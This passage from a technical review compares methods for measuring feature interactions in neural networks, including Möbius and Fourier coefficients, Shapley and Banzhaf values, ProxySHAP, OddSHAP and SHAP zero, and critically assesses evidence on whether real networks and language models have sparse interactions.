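*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which also fits boosted trees to random masks. It estimates Shapley and Banzhaf interaction scores, two summaries of the joint effect of a set of features. ProxySHAP computes these scores directly from the leaves of the trees, which in most of the paper's tests was from two to more than 10,000 times faster than computing them from ProxySPEX's Fourier coefficients.

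This speeds up the computation but does not by itself reduce the number of queries needed. The gain in accuracy per query comes mainly from keeping all the information in the trees. The version of ProxySPEX that Thies and colleagues tested truncates this information, keeping just enough coefficients to hold 95% of the trees' squared weight. As they raised this share towards 100%, ProxySPEX's results approached ProxySHAP's. Truncation makes an explanation short enough to read, but somewhat less accurate.

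ProxySHAP can also correct the trees' errors. It uses the same masks to estimate interaction scores for the difference between the network's outputs and the trees' predictions, then adds them to the trees' scores. With every possible mask, the corrected scores would be exact. With few masks, the correction can make the scores less accurate, because the variance of its estimates for Shapley interactions of up to $k\ge2$ features scales as $n^{k-1}/N$. For triples among 100 features, $N$ would have to be much larger than 10,000 to keep this variance low. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features.

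They compared the methods on 54 datasets, and ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX with both small and large numbers of queries. When they explained CLIP's scores for 30 pairs of images and captions, it also reached the same faithfulness as ProxySPEX with substantially fewer queries. Several details limit what this implies for language models:

- To give every method the same trees, they ran ProxySPEX with default settings of 100 trees, whereas Butler and colleagues chose between 500, 1,000 and 5,000 trees by cross-validation.
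- For the tables with more than 25 features, the model under study was itself a set of boosted trees, which may favour a surrogate made of trees. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that ProxySHAP kept its advantage on other kinds of models.
- The only language task in the benchmark had 14 features, so it provides no evidence about long texts.

CLIP needs even fewer runs because it encodes the image and the caption separately before comparing them. An experimenter can mask the two independently, encode each masked version once, and compare every masked image with every masked caption. For one version of CLIP, 1,000 runs gave about 26,000 values of $f$. The method requires access to the two encodings as well as the final score.

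Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, reduce the problem by estimating only *Shapley values*, the single-feature scores behind SHAP. Their method, OddSHAP, queries masks in pairs, each mask $m$ together with its opposite $\bar m$, which keeps exactly the features that $m$ removes. For a set $S$,

$$\chi_S(\bar m)=(-1)^{|S|}\chi_S(m),$$

so the terms of even degree are the same for both masks and cancel when we subtract one answer from the other:

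$$f(m)-f(\bar m)=2\sum_{|S|\text{ odd}}F(S)\,\chi_S(m).$$

Shapley values depend only on the odd-degree coefficients, so OddSHAP can ignore the even-degree ones. It uses ProxySPEX to find the large odd-degree coefficients, then refits them to the query results.

On eight benchmarks with 14 to 101 features and about 100 queries per feature, OddSHAP had an average rank of 1.5 among eleven methods. The next best method averaged 2.6, and a surrogate without the second fit averaged 5.0. On a 101-feature dataset of crime statistics, the second fit reduced the mean squared error from 5.3 to 0.13.

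OddSHAP uses interactions only to make the scores of single features more accurate. In the "never" and "fails" example, the pair has an even degree, so its coefficient cancels along with the constant, and OddSHAP does not detect the double negative. SHAP doesn't either.

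## Do different measures of interaction give the same answer?

Shapley values give each word a single number, so they don't show the double negative in "never fails". Other measures do show it, and some differ from Shapley values on whether a word raises or lowers the score. All these measures are weighted sums of Fourier coefficients, so an experimenter can compute them from the same queries. They differ in how they divide the effect of features that act together.

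### Möbius coefficients

Write $f(T)$ for the network's output when the mask keeps exactly the features in $T$. The *Möbius coefficient* of a set $S$, also called its Harsanyi interaction, is the part of $f(S)$ that smaller sets do not account for. For the empty set, it is the output with everything removed. For a single feature, it is the change from adding that feature to the empty input. For a pair, we take the output with both features present and subtract the constant and both single effects. In general,

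$$a(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}f(T),\qquad f(T)=\sum_{S\subseteq T}a(S).$$

The formula on the right writes $f$ as a sum of AND terms: $a(S)$ counts only if every feature in $S$ is present.

In the "never fails" example, the output was 0 with both words removed, −1 with either word alone and 2 with both present. The Möbius coefficients are therefore −1 for "never", −1 for "fails" and $2+1+1=4$ for the pair. *Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in a real sentiment model's coefficients for "Her acting never fails to impress". Each of the two words had a strongly negative coefficient, and the pair had a strongly positive one. All the coefficients added up to a score of 0.98. Removing "never" deletes every term that includes it, and the remaining terms added up to −0.96.

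To get Möbius coefficients from Fourier coefficients, note that the parity function of $T$ is a product of factors $1-2m_i$, one for each feature in $T$. Multiplying out gives an AND term with weight $(-2)^{|S|}$ for every subset $S$ of $T$. Collecting these terms gives

$$a(S)=(-2)^{|S|}\sum_{T\supseteq S}F(T).$$

With the Fourier coefficients from before, "never" gets $-2(-0.5+1)=-1$ and the pair gets $4\times1=4$.

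### Shapley and Banzhaf values

Suppose we add the features to an empty input one at a time, in random order. The *Shapley value* of a feature is the average change in the output when we add it. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1952 as a way to divide the winnings among the players of a cooperative game. The *Banzhaf value*, which comes from the study of voting power, is the average change in the output when we add the feature to a uniformly random subset of the others.

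An AND term affects the output only when the last of its features arrives. In a random order, each of its $|S|$ features is equally likely to be last. In a random subset, the other $|S|-1$ features are all present with probability $1/2^{|S|-1}$. So

$$\text{Shapley}(i)=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{a(S)}{|S|},\qquad \text{Banzhaf}(i)=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{a(S)}{2^{|S|-1}}.$$

In the SPEX paper, Kang and colleagues derive the same values from Fourier coefficients:

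$$\text{Shapley}(i)=-2\sum_{\substack{S\ni i\\|S|\text{ odd}}}\frac{F(S)}{|S|},\qquad \text{Banzhaf}(i)=-2F(\{i\}).$$

Both values are $-1+4/2=1$ for "never" and for "fails", because each word gets −1 for its own effect and half of the pair's 4. Each word therefore receives positive credit even though it lowers the score on its own. The value for "never" is the average of the two changes found earlier, −1 without "fails" and +3 with it, so adding "never" does not raise the score by 1 in either case.

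A function that adds 1 for each word present also has Shapley and Banzhaf values of 1 for each word, although its words do not interact. We therefore cannot tell a double negative from two positive words by these values alone.

Shapley and Banzhaf values agree here because both give each member of a pair half of the pair's effect. They differ for larger sets. In the majority vote of three features, with outputs ±1, each feature has a Shapley value of 2/3 and a Banzhaf value of 1. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the outputs for the complete and the empty input, which is 2 here. Banzhaf values don't have to, and in this example they add up to 3. The two measures can also differ by orders of magnitude. If the output is 1 when all of 20 words are present and 0 otherwise, each word has a Shapley value of 1/20 but a Banzhaf value of about 1/500,000, because a random subset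 almost never contains the other 19.

In a parity of two or more features, every feature has a Banzhaf value of zero. The Shapley values are also zero in a parity of four features, but in a parity of five they are −0.4 each. This is because Shapley values divide up the difference between the outputs for the complete and empty inputs. With four features both outputs are +1, but with five the output is +1 for the empty input and −1 for the complete one, so the five features share a difference of −2 equally.

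### Indices with a maximum set size

An *interaction index* of order $\ell$ gives scores only to sets of up to $\ell$ features, so it has to assign the effects of larger sets to smaller ones. The three main indices do this differently:

- *Shapley-Taylor* keeps the Möbius coefficients of sets smaller than $\ell$, and divides every other AND term equally among its subsets of size $\ell$. A set of size $\ell$ gets $\sum_{T\supseteq S}a(T)/\binom{|T|}{\ell}$.
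- *Faith-Banzhaf* is the sum of AND terms on sets of up to $\ell$ features that best fits $f$ on uniformly random masks. By Parseval's identity, the best fit keeps the Fourier coefficients up to degree $\ell$, so a set gets $(-2)^{|S|}\sum_{T\supseteq S,\,|T|\le\ell}F(T)$.
- *Faith-Shap* is the same kind of fit with different weights, which favour masks that keep almost everything or almost nothing. It starts from the Möbius coefficients and spreads each larger AND term over the smaller sets inside it. At order 2, for example, an AND term on $t>2$ features adds $\frac{6}{t(t+1)}$ of its coefficient to the score of each pair it contains, and subtracts $\frac{2(t-2)}{t(t+1)}$ of it from the score of each single feature.

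At order 1, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give Shapley values, and Faith-Banzhaf gives Banzhaf values. At order $\ell$, all three indices equal the Möbius coefficients if no AND term involves more than $\ell$ features. For "never fails" at order 2, they therefore give −1 for each word and 4 for the pair.

The measures give different answers whenever the function has larger terms. The table shows their scores for a function that equals 1 if three features are all present and 0 otherwise.

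| Measure | Each single feature | Each pair | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficient | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | – | – |
| Banzhaf value | 1/4 | – | – |
| Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | 0 | 1/3 | – |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | −1/6 | 1/2 | – |
| Faith-Banzhaf, order 2 | −1/4 | 1/2 | – |

Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf give each feature a positive score at order 1 but a negative score at order 2, even though adding a feature never lowers this function's output. The negative scores offset the pair terms, which would otherwise make the predicted output too high when only two features are present. So a negative score from these indices is not evidence that a feature lowers the output.

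The choice of index also affects faithfulness. For film reviews of 16 to 31 words, Kang and colleagues report an average $R^2$ at order 2 of 0.93 for Faith-Banzhaf, 0.89 for Faith-Shap and 0.46 for Shapley-Taylor. The comparison favours Faith-Banzhaf because it is defined as the best fit on uniformly random masks, which are the masks used to measure $R^2$. Errors in estimating the scores probably also explain some of the gap, since the $R^2$ of Shapley-Taylor at order 3 on the same reviews was −711, too low for the definition alone to explain.

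### Sparse in one basis, dense in another

A function with few Fourier coefficients can have many Möbius coefficients, and vice versa. The AND of five features has a single Möbius coefficient, equal to 1, but 32 Fourier coefficients of size 1/32. The 31 non-constant Fourier coefficients contribute equally, so a surrogate that keeps ten of them has a faithfulness of 10/31.

The parity of five features has one nonzero Fourier coefficient but 32 nonzero Möbius coefficients, one for each subset of the features. The Möbius coefficients double in size with each feature added to the subset, from 1 for the empty set to 32 for all five. They largely cancel when summed, leaving an output of +1 or −1.

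The OR of five features is dense in both bases, with 31 Möbius coefficients of ±1 and 32 nonzero Fourier coefficients. Butler and colleagues derive a conversion from Fourier coefficients to a third basis of OR terms, in which this function has only one nonzero coefficient. So the number of interactions a network uses is defined only relative to a basis.

### Searching for Möbius coefficients directly

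If a network mostly computes ANDs, it is natural to search for the Möbius coefficients directly. The 2024 paper by Kang and colleagues introduced the Sparse Möbius Transform to do this. Like the sparse Walsh-Hadamard transform, it sorts the coefficients into bins and peels off the ones it has identified. Unlike that transform, it identifies sets by removing features. Removing a feature from every query in a batch eliminates all the AND terms that include it.

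For example, take two queries that both contain "fails" and differ only in whether they contain "never". The output is −1 without "never" and 2 with it, so the terms without "never" add up to −1 and those with it add up to 3. Removing "fails" from both queries changes the outputs to 0 and −1, so the totals become 0 and −1. The total for terms without "never" drops to 0, as we would expect of a single term that includes "fails" and has a coefficient of −1. The total for terms with "never" changes from 3 to −1. A single term's total would either stay the same or drop to 0, so there must be at least two terms with "never".

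Removing several features at once makes a term disappear if the term's set contains at least one of them. This is the same problem as *group testing*, which Robert Dorfman described in 1943 as a way to find soldiers with syphilis. Pooling blood samples takes fewer tests than checking everyone separately, because a pool is positive if at least one person in it is infected. Similarly, three well-chosen removals, rather than six, are enough to identify one feature out of six. For $K$ terms with at most $t$ features each, the algorithm needs on the order of $Kt\log n$ queries.

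The proof assumes that the sets are drawn at random and that all other coefficients are zero, or at least behave like random noise. In simulations with 1,000 features and 100 nonzero coefficients, the algorithm recovered the function perfectly from on the order of 100,000 queries, about $10^{-294}$ percent of the possible masks.

Kang and colleagues also tested the algorithm on real models with small inputs, including film reviews of 17 to 38 words and passages of 15 sentences. With the same number of terms, its surrogates were up to twice as faithful as those made from Shapley or Banzhaf values. On the passages, which came with multiple-choice questions, its surrogates had little advantage over the best additive surrogate. The researchers suggest this is because a single sentence usually contains the answer.

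A year later, Kang and colleagues reported in the SPEX paper that the algorithm fails in practice because the Möbius basis amplifies noise. Each Möbius coefficient is a sum of $2^{|S|}$ outputs with plus and minus signs, with no averaging to reduce their errors. If each output has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the coefficient's error has standard deviation $2^{|S|/2}\sigma$, which is about $5.7\sigma$ for five features and $32\sigma$ for ten. A Fourier coefficient is an average, so its error shrinks as the number of queries grows. The 2024 proof for noisy functions does not account for this amplification because it assumes noise of a fixed size in the bin totals, after the outputs have been added and subtracted.

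SPEX therefore searches in the Fourier basis, then converts the surrogate into AND terms. The conversion is exact for the surrogate, but it magnifies any difference between the surrogate and the network. If the search misses a Fourier coefficient of 0.05 on a set of five words, the mean squared error rises by only 0.0025, but the Möbius coefficient of that set changes by $32\times0.05=1.6$. A surrogate can therefore predict the network well on random masks and still give badly wrong Möbius coefficients for large sets.

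### One surrogate for thousands of explanations

The methods for language models start again with every new input. Tsui, Musharaf and colleagues (2024), in *SHAP zero Explains Genomic Models with Near-zero Marginal Cost*, instead fit one Fourier surrogate to a whole model and derive every explanation from it. They can do this because their inputs are DNA sequences of a fixed length $n$. The surrogate, which they call a sketch, covers all $4^n$ sequences of the letters A, C, G and T, and fitting it needs no masking. Because there are four letters, the Fourier expansion uses complex numbers instead of signs. The search again uses bins and peeling, and takes on the order of $sn^2$ queries for $s$ coefficients.

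To explain one sequence, SHAP zero converts the sketch into Möbius coefficients centred on that sequence. Each coefficient $M(k)$ is the joint effect of a combination $k$ of substitutions, such as an A at position 3 and a T at position 7. The Shapley value of position $i$ is then

$$-\sum_{k\ni i}\frac{M(k)}{|k|\,4^{|k|}},$$

where $|k|$ is the number of positions that $k$ changes. Tsui and colleagues treat an absent letter as an average over all four letters, so $1/4^{|k|}$ is the probability that random letters produce exactly these substitutions. The minus sign is there because keeping the original letter prevents them. None of this takes further queries.

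Tsui and colleagues applied the method to two models. TIGER is a convolutional network that predicts how well a guide RNA directs Cas13d, an enzyme that cuts RNA, to its target. inDelphi predicts how cells repair DNA after the enzyme Cas9 cuts it. The researchers studied its prediction of how often this repair causes a *frameshift*. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so inserting or deleting a number of letters that isn't a multiple of three changes how they read everything after it.

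The table compares SHAP zero with KernelSHAP, which is a standard way to estimate Shapley values, and with SHAP-IQ, which estimates interaction indices. SHAP zero does some of its computation only once, and its time for each sequence includes an equal share of the time that takes.

| | TIGER | inDelphi |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence length | 26 | 40 |
| Sequences explained | 1,038 | 134 |
| Faithfulness of the sketch (R²) | 0.55 | 0.82 |
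| Correlation with KernelSHAP's values | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Time per sequence for Shapley values, SHAP zero / KernelSHAP | 6.5 s / 109 s | 40 min / 55 min |
| Time per sequence for interactions, SHAP zero / SHAP-IQ | 6.5 s / 2 h | 40 min / 37 h |

SHAP zero took about two hours in total for TIGER and almost four days for inDelphi. For TIGER, its total time fell below KernelSHAP's after 61 sequences. DeepSHAP, which uses the network's internals, would take less total time than SHAP zero for up to about 25,000 sequences, but it does not estimate interactions.

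The sketches also predicted laboratory measurements on held-out sequences better than additive and pairwise models did. For TIGER, the correlation was 0.58, compared with 0.44 for the additive model and 0.48 for the pairwise one. For inDelphi, it was 0.74, compared with 0.37 and 0.47. Tsui and colleagues take this as a sign that larger interactions matter. But the simpler models were fitted only to the training sequences, using laboratory scores for TIGER and inDelphi's own predictions for inDelphi. The sketches came from queries across all possible sequences, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of interactions.

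The strongest evidence comes from the patterns, or motifs, that SHAP zero found in inDelphi. The cut falls between positions 20 and 21. One of the top interactions that raised the predicted frameshift frequency was the letters GC at positions 17–18 and 21–22. When the same short motif occurs on both sides of a cut, a cell can join the two copies and lose one copy and the letters between them. Here it would lose the four letters at positions 17–20, which causes a frameshift. One of the top interactions that lowered the frequency was TC at positions 18–19 and 21–22, a repeat that leads to the loss of three letters and so does not cause a frameshift. Biologists already knew this repair mechanism, so it provides an independent check. Each repeat involves four positions, but the researchers limited SHAP-IQ to sets of three to keep its running time manageable.

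For TIGER, the letters C and G in the *seed region*, where the guide first attaches to its target, accounted for 47% of SHAP zero's top positive Shapley values and 56% of KernelSHAP's.

### When two correct analyses disagree

The right measure depends on what we want to know.

| What we want to know | Measure | Value for "never" |
|---|---|---|
| The effect of adding a feature to an empty input | Möbius coefficient | −1 |
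| A feature's share of the difference between the complete and the empty input | Shapley value | 1 |
| The average effect of adding a feature to a random subset of the others | Banzhaf value | 1 |
| The effect of adding a feature when all the others are present | Sum of the Möbius coefficients of all sets that contain it | 3 |

For larger sets, Fourier coefficients identify the terms that best predict the output on random masks. Multiplying $F(S)$ by $(-2)^{|S|}$ gives the *Banzhaf interaction index*, the joint effect of the features in $S$ averaged over random choices of the other features. Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap are suitable when we want the best prediction using only small sets.

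Predicting what would happen if "never" were deleted from the actual sentence requires the value of 3, which takes only two queries to compute. Two analysts can correctly report −1 and +1 for the same network if they use different measures, and more queries will not remove the difference. For an additive function, all four numbers in the table would be equal, so a difference between correctly computed values is evidence of an interaction.

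A function has only one set of *Shapley* values, so if two analysts report different values, either at least one of them is wrong or they are studying different functions. KernelSHAP replaced absent letters with those in 30 training sequences, whereas SHAP zero averaged over all four letters equally. The correlations of 0.83 and 0.84 between their values therefore reflect both estimation errors and the different ways of handling absent letters.

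## Are real networks as sparse as the methods assume?

Goldreich-Levin, SPEX and ProxySPEX are useful only if a few Fourier coefficients hold most of a function's variance. The low-degree algorithm instead requires the variance to come from coefficients on small sets of features. Neither property implies the other, so evidence that networks prefer "simple" functions may support only one of them.

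When a trained network is sparse, the reason may be the task. A few words often settle whether a film review is positive, so any accurate sentiment classifier might be sparse on film reviews. Its sparsity there would not tell us whether the same kind of network would be sparse on a harder problem.

The results so far are mixed. TurboAE's blocks are sparse, but the networks that Koriche and Bounia trained on larger tables are not. SPEX's surrogates also leave much of the variance unexplained on long inputs.

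### Random networks favour simple functions

Some theorists look for an explanation in untrained networks. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a small network with seven binary inputs and one binary output. There are $2^{128}$, or about $3\times10^{38}$, possible functions from those inputs to that output. They drew the weights at random many times and recorded which function the network computed. Some functions appeared again and again, whereas the same one would almost never appear twice if all functions were equally likely. The lists of outputs of these repeated functions were easy to compress.

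They explain this with an upper bound on a function's probability, which falls exponentially as the function's complexity rises. Simple functions can still be rare, because the bound sets no minimum probability. "Simple" here means easy to describe, which is different from low-degree. For example, the parity of all seven inputs has a very short description but the highest possible degree.

Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, address degree directly. Write the inputs as +1 and −1, and draw the weights independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. The correlation between a random network's outputs on two inputs then depends only on how many positions the inputs differ in. It follows that the network's Fourier coefficients are uncorrelated, and that the variance of the coefficient on $S$ depends only on the size of $S$. If we write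 $\mu_k$ for this variance when $S$ has $k$ members, Yang and Salman prove that

$$\mu_0\ge\mu_2\ge\mu_4\ge\dots\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mu_1\ge\mu_3\ge\mu_5\ge\dots$$

for very wide networks. A coefficient on a small set therefore tends to be at least as large as one on a bigger set whose size is also even, or also odd. How much larger depends on the design. In deep networks with S-shaped activation functions and large initial weights, Yang and Salman found that the preference for low degree almost disappears.

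This result gives no reason to expect sparsity. Coefficients for sets of the same size have the same variance, so a random network with 1,000 inputs has 1,000 single-feature coefficients of similar typical size. A falling $\mu_k$ also doesn't guarantee that most of the weight has low degree, because the number of sets grows with $k$. For example, ten features form 10 sets of size one and 252 sets of size five.

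Both results describe networks before training. To extend them to trained networks, Valle-Pérez and colleagues assume that training picks more or less at random among the weights that fit the data. The bias would then determine which function training tends to find among those that fit the training examples equally well. If only a complicated function fits, training has to find it or fail.

### Sensitivity in transformers

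Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, have a further bias. The *average sensitivity* of a function with outputs ±1 is the number of features, on average over random inputs, that would change the output if someone flipped them one at a time. Flipping feature $i$ reverses the parity functions of all sets that contain $i$, and the output changes with probability $\sum_{S\ni i}F(S)^2$. Adding this up over all features gives

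$$\text{average sensitivity}=\sum_S|S|\,F(S)^2 .$$

The squared coefficients of such a function add up to 1, so its average sensitivity is the average number of features in a set, with each set weighted by its squared coefficient. If the average sensitivity is $s$, sets with more than $k$ features have less than $s/k$ of the total weight. The parity of $n$ features has the highest possible average sensitivity, $n$.

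Hahn and Rofin (2024) prove in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that transformers whose output is sensitive to many parts of a long input sit at isolated points in weight space. A small change to the weights spoils the function, so training is unlikely to find it or stay there. They use this to explain why transformers struggle to learn parity on long strings and tend to generalise towards functions with low sensitivity and low degree.

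The theorem shows that sensitive functions become hard for a transformer to learn as strings get longer, but it does not rule out a transformer computing them. Like the result about random networks, it concerns degree rather than sparsity. A function can have low sensitivity without being sparse. The majority vote of 1,001 features, for example, has an average sensitivity of only about 25, but it has 1,001 equal coefficients on single features alone.

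### Three conditions for sparsity

One proof does concern sparsity itself, though the sparsity of Möbius coefficients, the weights of AND terms. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives in DNNs* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024) shows that a network has few large Möbius coefficients on a given input if three conditions hold. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) restates these conditions. Let $\bar u(k)$ be the average of $f(m)-f(0)$ over all masks $m$ that keep exactly $k$ features, where $f(0)$ is the output with everything removed.

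1. No set of more than $M$ features has a nonzero Möbius coefficient.
2. Keeping more features never lowers the average output: $\bar u(k')\le\bar u(k)$ whenever $k'<k$.
3. The average output does not collapse when features are removed: for some constant $p>0$, $\bar u(k')\ge(k'/k)^p\,\bar u(k)$ whenever $k'<k$.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, argue that real models usually meet these conditions. In their view, interactions among very many features are overfitted patterns that a well-trained network is unlikely to learn. They also expect a network to be more confident when it sees more of the input, and to cope with partly hidden inputs because these are common in practice. These arguments make the conditions plausible, but they are not measurements. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Layerwise Change of Knowledge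 in Neural Networks*, acknowledge that it is still difficult to check strictly whether a network satisfies the conditions.

The "never fails" example breaks the second condition, because $\bar u$ goes from 0 down to −1 and then up to 2. One double negative might not matter in a long review, because the condition concerns averages over all the words, but a short text with a strong reversal of meaning can violate it.

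A network can be sparse without meeting the conditions. For example, an AND of two features has only one nonzero Möbius coefficient, but it fails the third condition because keeping only one of the features has no effect.

The proof rules out exponentially many large coefficients, but a method like SPEX needs there to be at most a few hundred. For example, a function that outputs $k(k+1)/2$ when the mask keeps $k$ features has a Möbius coefficient of 1 on every single feature and every pair, and zero on everything else. It satisfies all three conditions, with $M=2$ and $p=2$. With ten features it has 55 equal coefficients, and with 1,000 it has 500,500. That is a tiny fraction of the $2^{1000}$ possible coefficients, but nobody could read an explanation that long, and no short list of terms would approximate the function well.

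### Splitting the output into AND and OR terms

Most measurements of sparsity in this line of research use OR terms as well as AND terms. An OR term adds its weight to the output if *at least one* of its features is present. OR terms are useful for redundant features, which would otherwise need many AND terms.

To find both kinds of term, the researchers divide the network's output on each mask into two parts:

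$$f_{\text{and}}(m)=\tfrac12f(m)+\gamma_m,\qquad f_{\text{or}}(m)=\tfrac12f(m)-\gamma_m .$$

They write the first part as a sum of AND terms and the second as a sum of OR terms. The two parts add up to $f(m)$ for any values of $\gamma_m$, so an optimiser can pick the values that minimise the sum of the terms' absolute weights. This tends to make many of the weights zero.

For "never fails", the AND terms alone have weights of −1 on each word and 4 on the pair, a total of 6 in absolute value. Moving part of the output into an OR term reduces the total to 4:

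- OR of "never" and "fails": −1
- AND of "never" and "fails": +3

Both descriptions give the correct output on all four masks. In the AND version, each word lowers the score on its own and the pair raises it, while the AND-OR version has no term for either word alone. The number of interactions and the sizes of their sets therefore depend partly on the procedure that searches for the sparsest description.

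This is a legitimate way to find a short description, but it weakens two arguments often made with it. Any list of $2^n$ numbers, even random ones, can be matched exactly by such terms, so an exact match to the outputs on all $2^n$ masks is not evidence about the network, although the papers present it as a guarantee that the explanation is faithful. The only evidence is the small number of terms needed for a *close* match.

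The sparsity proof also does not cover this procedure directly. Cheng and colleagues note that nobody had proved sparsity for AND and OR terms together. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers an extension that uses the fact that an OR term becomes an AND term if you swap the roles of "kept" and "removed". But it applies the theorem separately to $f_{\text{and}}$ and $f_{\text{or}}$, so each part would have to satisfy the three conditions. The optimiser creates these parts, and the conditions could hold for the network's output without holding for either part.

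Lou et al. and Zhang et al. also let the optimiser adjust each output by up to 1% of the difference between the outputs for the complete and the empty input. Zhang et al. justify this because small noise in the outputs can strongly affect the terms for large sets. The Möbius basis's sensitivity to noise also led Kang et al. to search in the Fourier basis instead.

Small adjustments to the outputs can change the terms a lot. Half of each adjustment goes into each part, and an AND term on ten words adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so the adjustments can change its weight by up to $0.5\times1{,}024\times0.01\approx5$ times the difference between the complete and the empty input. For a pair of words, the limit is 0.02 times that difference. The procedure can therefore remove terms on large sets much more easily than terms on small ones, which makes a shortage of large sets in the results weaker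 evidence than it seems.

### How few is few?

Cheng and colleagues counted the terms in image classifiers. They trained two convolutional networks and a plain seven-layer network on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). They used only a few image patches as features to keep the number of masks manageable. They found about 21.8 strong AND and OR interactions per image on MNIST and 45.6 on CIFAR-10. All other terms had very small effects.

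Lou and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both give a typical range of 50 to 150 interactions per input for language models. Lou and colleagues masked ten words of each prompt, which takes 1,024 queries, and left the rest in place. Qin and colleagues do not fix the number of words. They report that the strongest 3% to 5% of all AND and OR terms closely match a model's outputs. One of their examples, a multiple-choice question about which animal does not lay eggs, has 13 words including the options.

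The table compares these numbers with the number of small sets that the same words can form.

| | 10 words | 13 words |
|---|---|---|
| Possible masks | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| Possible AND and OR terms | 2,048 | 16,384 |
| Terms reported as sufficient or strong | 50–150 | 490–820 (3–5%) |
| Sets of up to two words | 56 | 92 |
| Sets of up to three words | 176 | 378 |

The number of terms, 50 to 150, is 5% to 15% of the number of outputs, 1,024. This is a fairer measure of sparsity than the 2% to 7% we get by dividing by all 2,048 terms, because AND terms alone can always reproduce every output, so the other 1,024 terms are unnecessary for any function. An arbitrary list of 1,024 numbers would need about 1,024 terms, so 50 to 150 terms compress the outputs by a factor of roughly 7 to 20.

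However, a function could be compressed just as much without any sparsity among small sets of words. A function that used all the single words, pairs and triples from ten words would have 175 terms besides the constant. A count of 50 to 150 is therefore good evidence that the function has some simple structure, but not that a few of the interactions among small sets stand out from the rest. For 13 words, the 490 to 820 terms outnumber all the sets of up to three words.

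Whether these methods can handle long inputs depends on how the number of terms needed grows with the number of words. If it were always 3% of the terms, 20 words would need about 63,000 terms, and no method could recover the terms for a whole page. If it stayed near 100, searching for sparse functions would work well. Experiments with one fixed number of words cannot distinguish these cases. The studies of SPEX and ProxySPEX provide better evidence because they use hundreds of words and measure faithfulness on fresh masks. ProxySPEX needed only about 200 Fourier coefficients for sentiment and captioning, which favours the second case for those tasks.

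The two counts are also in different bases. An AND or OR of $t$ features has $2^t$ Fourier coefficients, so 100 terms on pairs and triples have at most 800 in total. A few terms on nine or ten words each could make all 1,024 Fourier coefficients nonzero. A short list of AND and OR terms therefore helps a Fourier method only if each term involves few features.

To illustrate sparsity, Lou et al. and Zhang et al. pool the interactions from 20 inputs, divide them all by the largest, and plot them in descending order. The curves drop sharply towards zero. But if one input has much stronger interactions than the other 19, this scaling makes every interaction in the other inputs look small. A separate curve for each input would avoid this.

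The choice of which words to mask also matters. Zhang and colleagues report that fewer than ten segments of text are often enough to capture how a model reaches its prediction. But they test this only by masking the chosen segments. The rest of the text stays in place, so the test cannot detect interactions that involve it. In an additional experiment on longer instructions, Qin and colleagues never mask "stop words" from a standard list. That list includes "no" and "not", and negation is an obvious source of interactions.

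Independent replication would also help. Quanshi Zhang is the corresponding author of three of these four studies and Wen Shen of the fourth, and both co-wrote the sparsity proof.

### Do language models share interactions?

If interactions are real patterns in what models have learned, we would expect different models to share some. Lou and colleagues tested this on 16 open models, including several generations of Qwen and LLaMA, with 20 sentences from financial texts and 20 from Wikipedia. For each pair of models they compared, they chose a next word that both models ranked highly and used its log-odds as the value function. They counted an interaction as shared if it was strong in both models and had the same sign.

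Depending on the models, 2 to 22 interactions were shared and 58 to 78 were not. The shared ones were stronger on average, involved fewer words, and mostly raised the score of the predicted word. The effects of the unshared ones largely cancelled out. Lou and colleagues conclude that advanced models may be converging on a common set of patterns.

Two models would share some interactions by chance. If each had 80 strong terms out of about 2,000, two random lists would have about three terms in common, and half of those would agree in sign. If all the strong terms involved at most three words, chance would produce about nine shared interactions. The lower end of the range is hard to interpret without such a baseline. Chance does not explain why shared interactions are stronger and mostly positive, but choosing a word that both models rate highly may contribute to that.

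Lou and colleagues also calculate how much of the score comes from shared interactions:

$$\kappa=\frac{|\text{sum of shared effects}|}{|\text{sum of shared effects}|+|\text{sum of other effects}|},$$

averaged over inputs. Among the more advanced models, $\kappa$ was between 61% and 77%. This measure lets the other interactions cancel before the comparison. Suppose the shared effects add up to 2, and the others consist of +10 and −9. Then $\kappa$ is two thirds, even though the shared interactions have less than a tenth of the total strength. A high $\kappa$ is therefore compatible with two models that behave very differently on masked inputs, where the other effects need not cancel.

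Older models such as BERT and RoBERTa had lower values. The researchers attribute this to weaker models relying on peculiar patterns. Another possible cause is that BERT and RoBERTa learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, not to predict the next word. Some of the similarity between families arises because the DeepSeek model in the comparison is a LLaMA model that DeepSeek trained further.

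### Changing the format of a prompt

Qin and colleagues tested whether interactions persist after a trivial change to the prompt. They gave 50 open models multiple-choice questions in five formats, which differed only in details such as "Answer" or "ANSWER", one colon or two, and "A." or "A)". The features were the words in the question and options, which were the same in every format.

When the new format changed the answer, about half of the strong interactions reversed sign, and only 2.7% to 6.8% kept both their sign and their approximate size. When the answer stayed the same, the interactions were more stable, but most still reversed sign or changed in size by more than a factor of two.

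To compare models, the researchers average the following quantity over all interactions that are strong in at least one of two formats:

$$\frac{|I-I'|}{(|I|+|I'|)/2},$$

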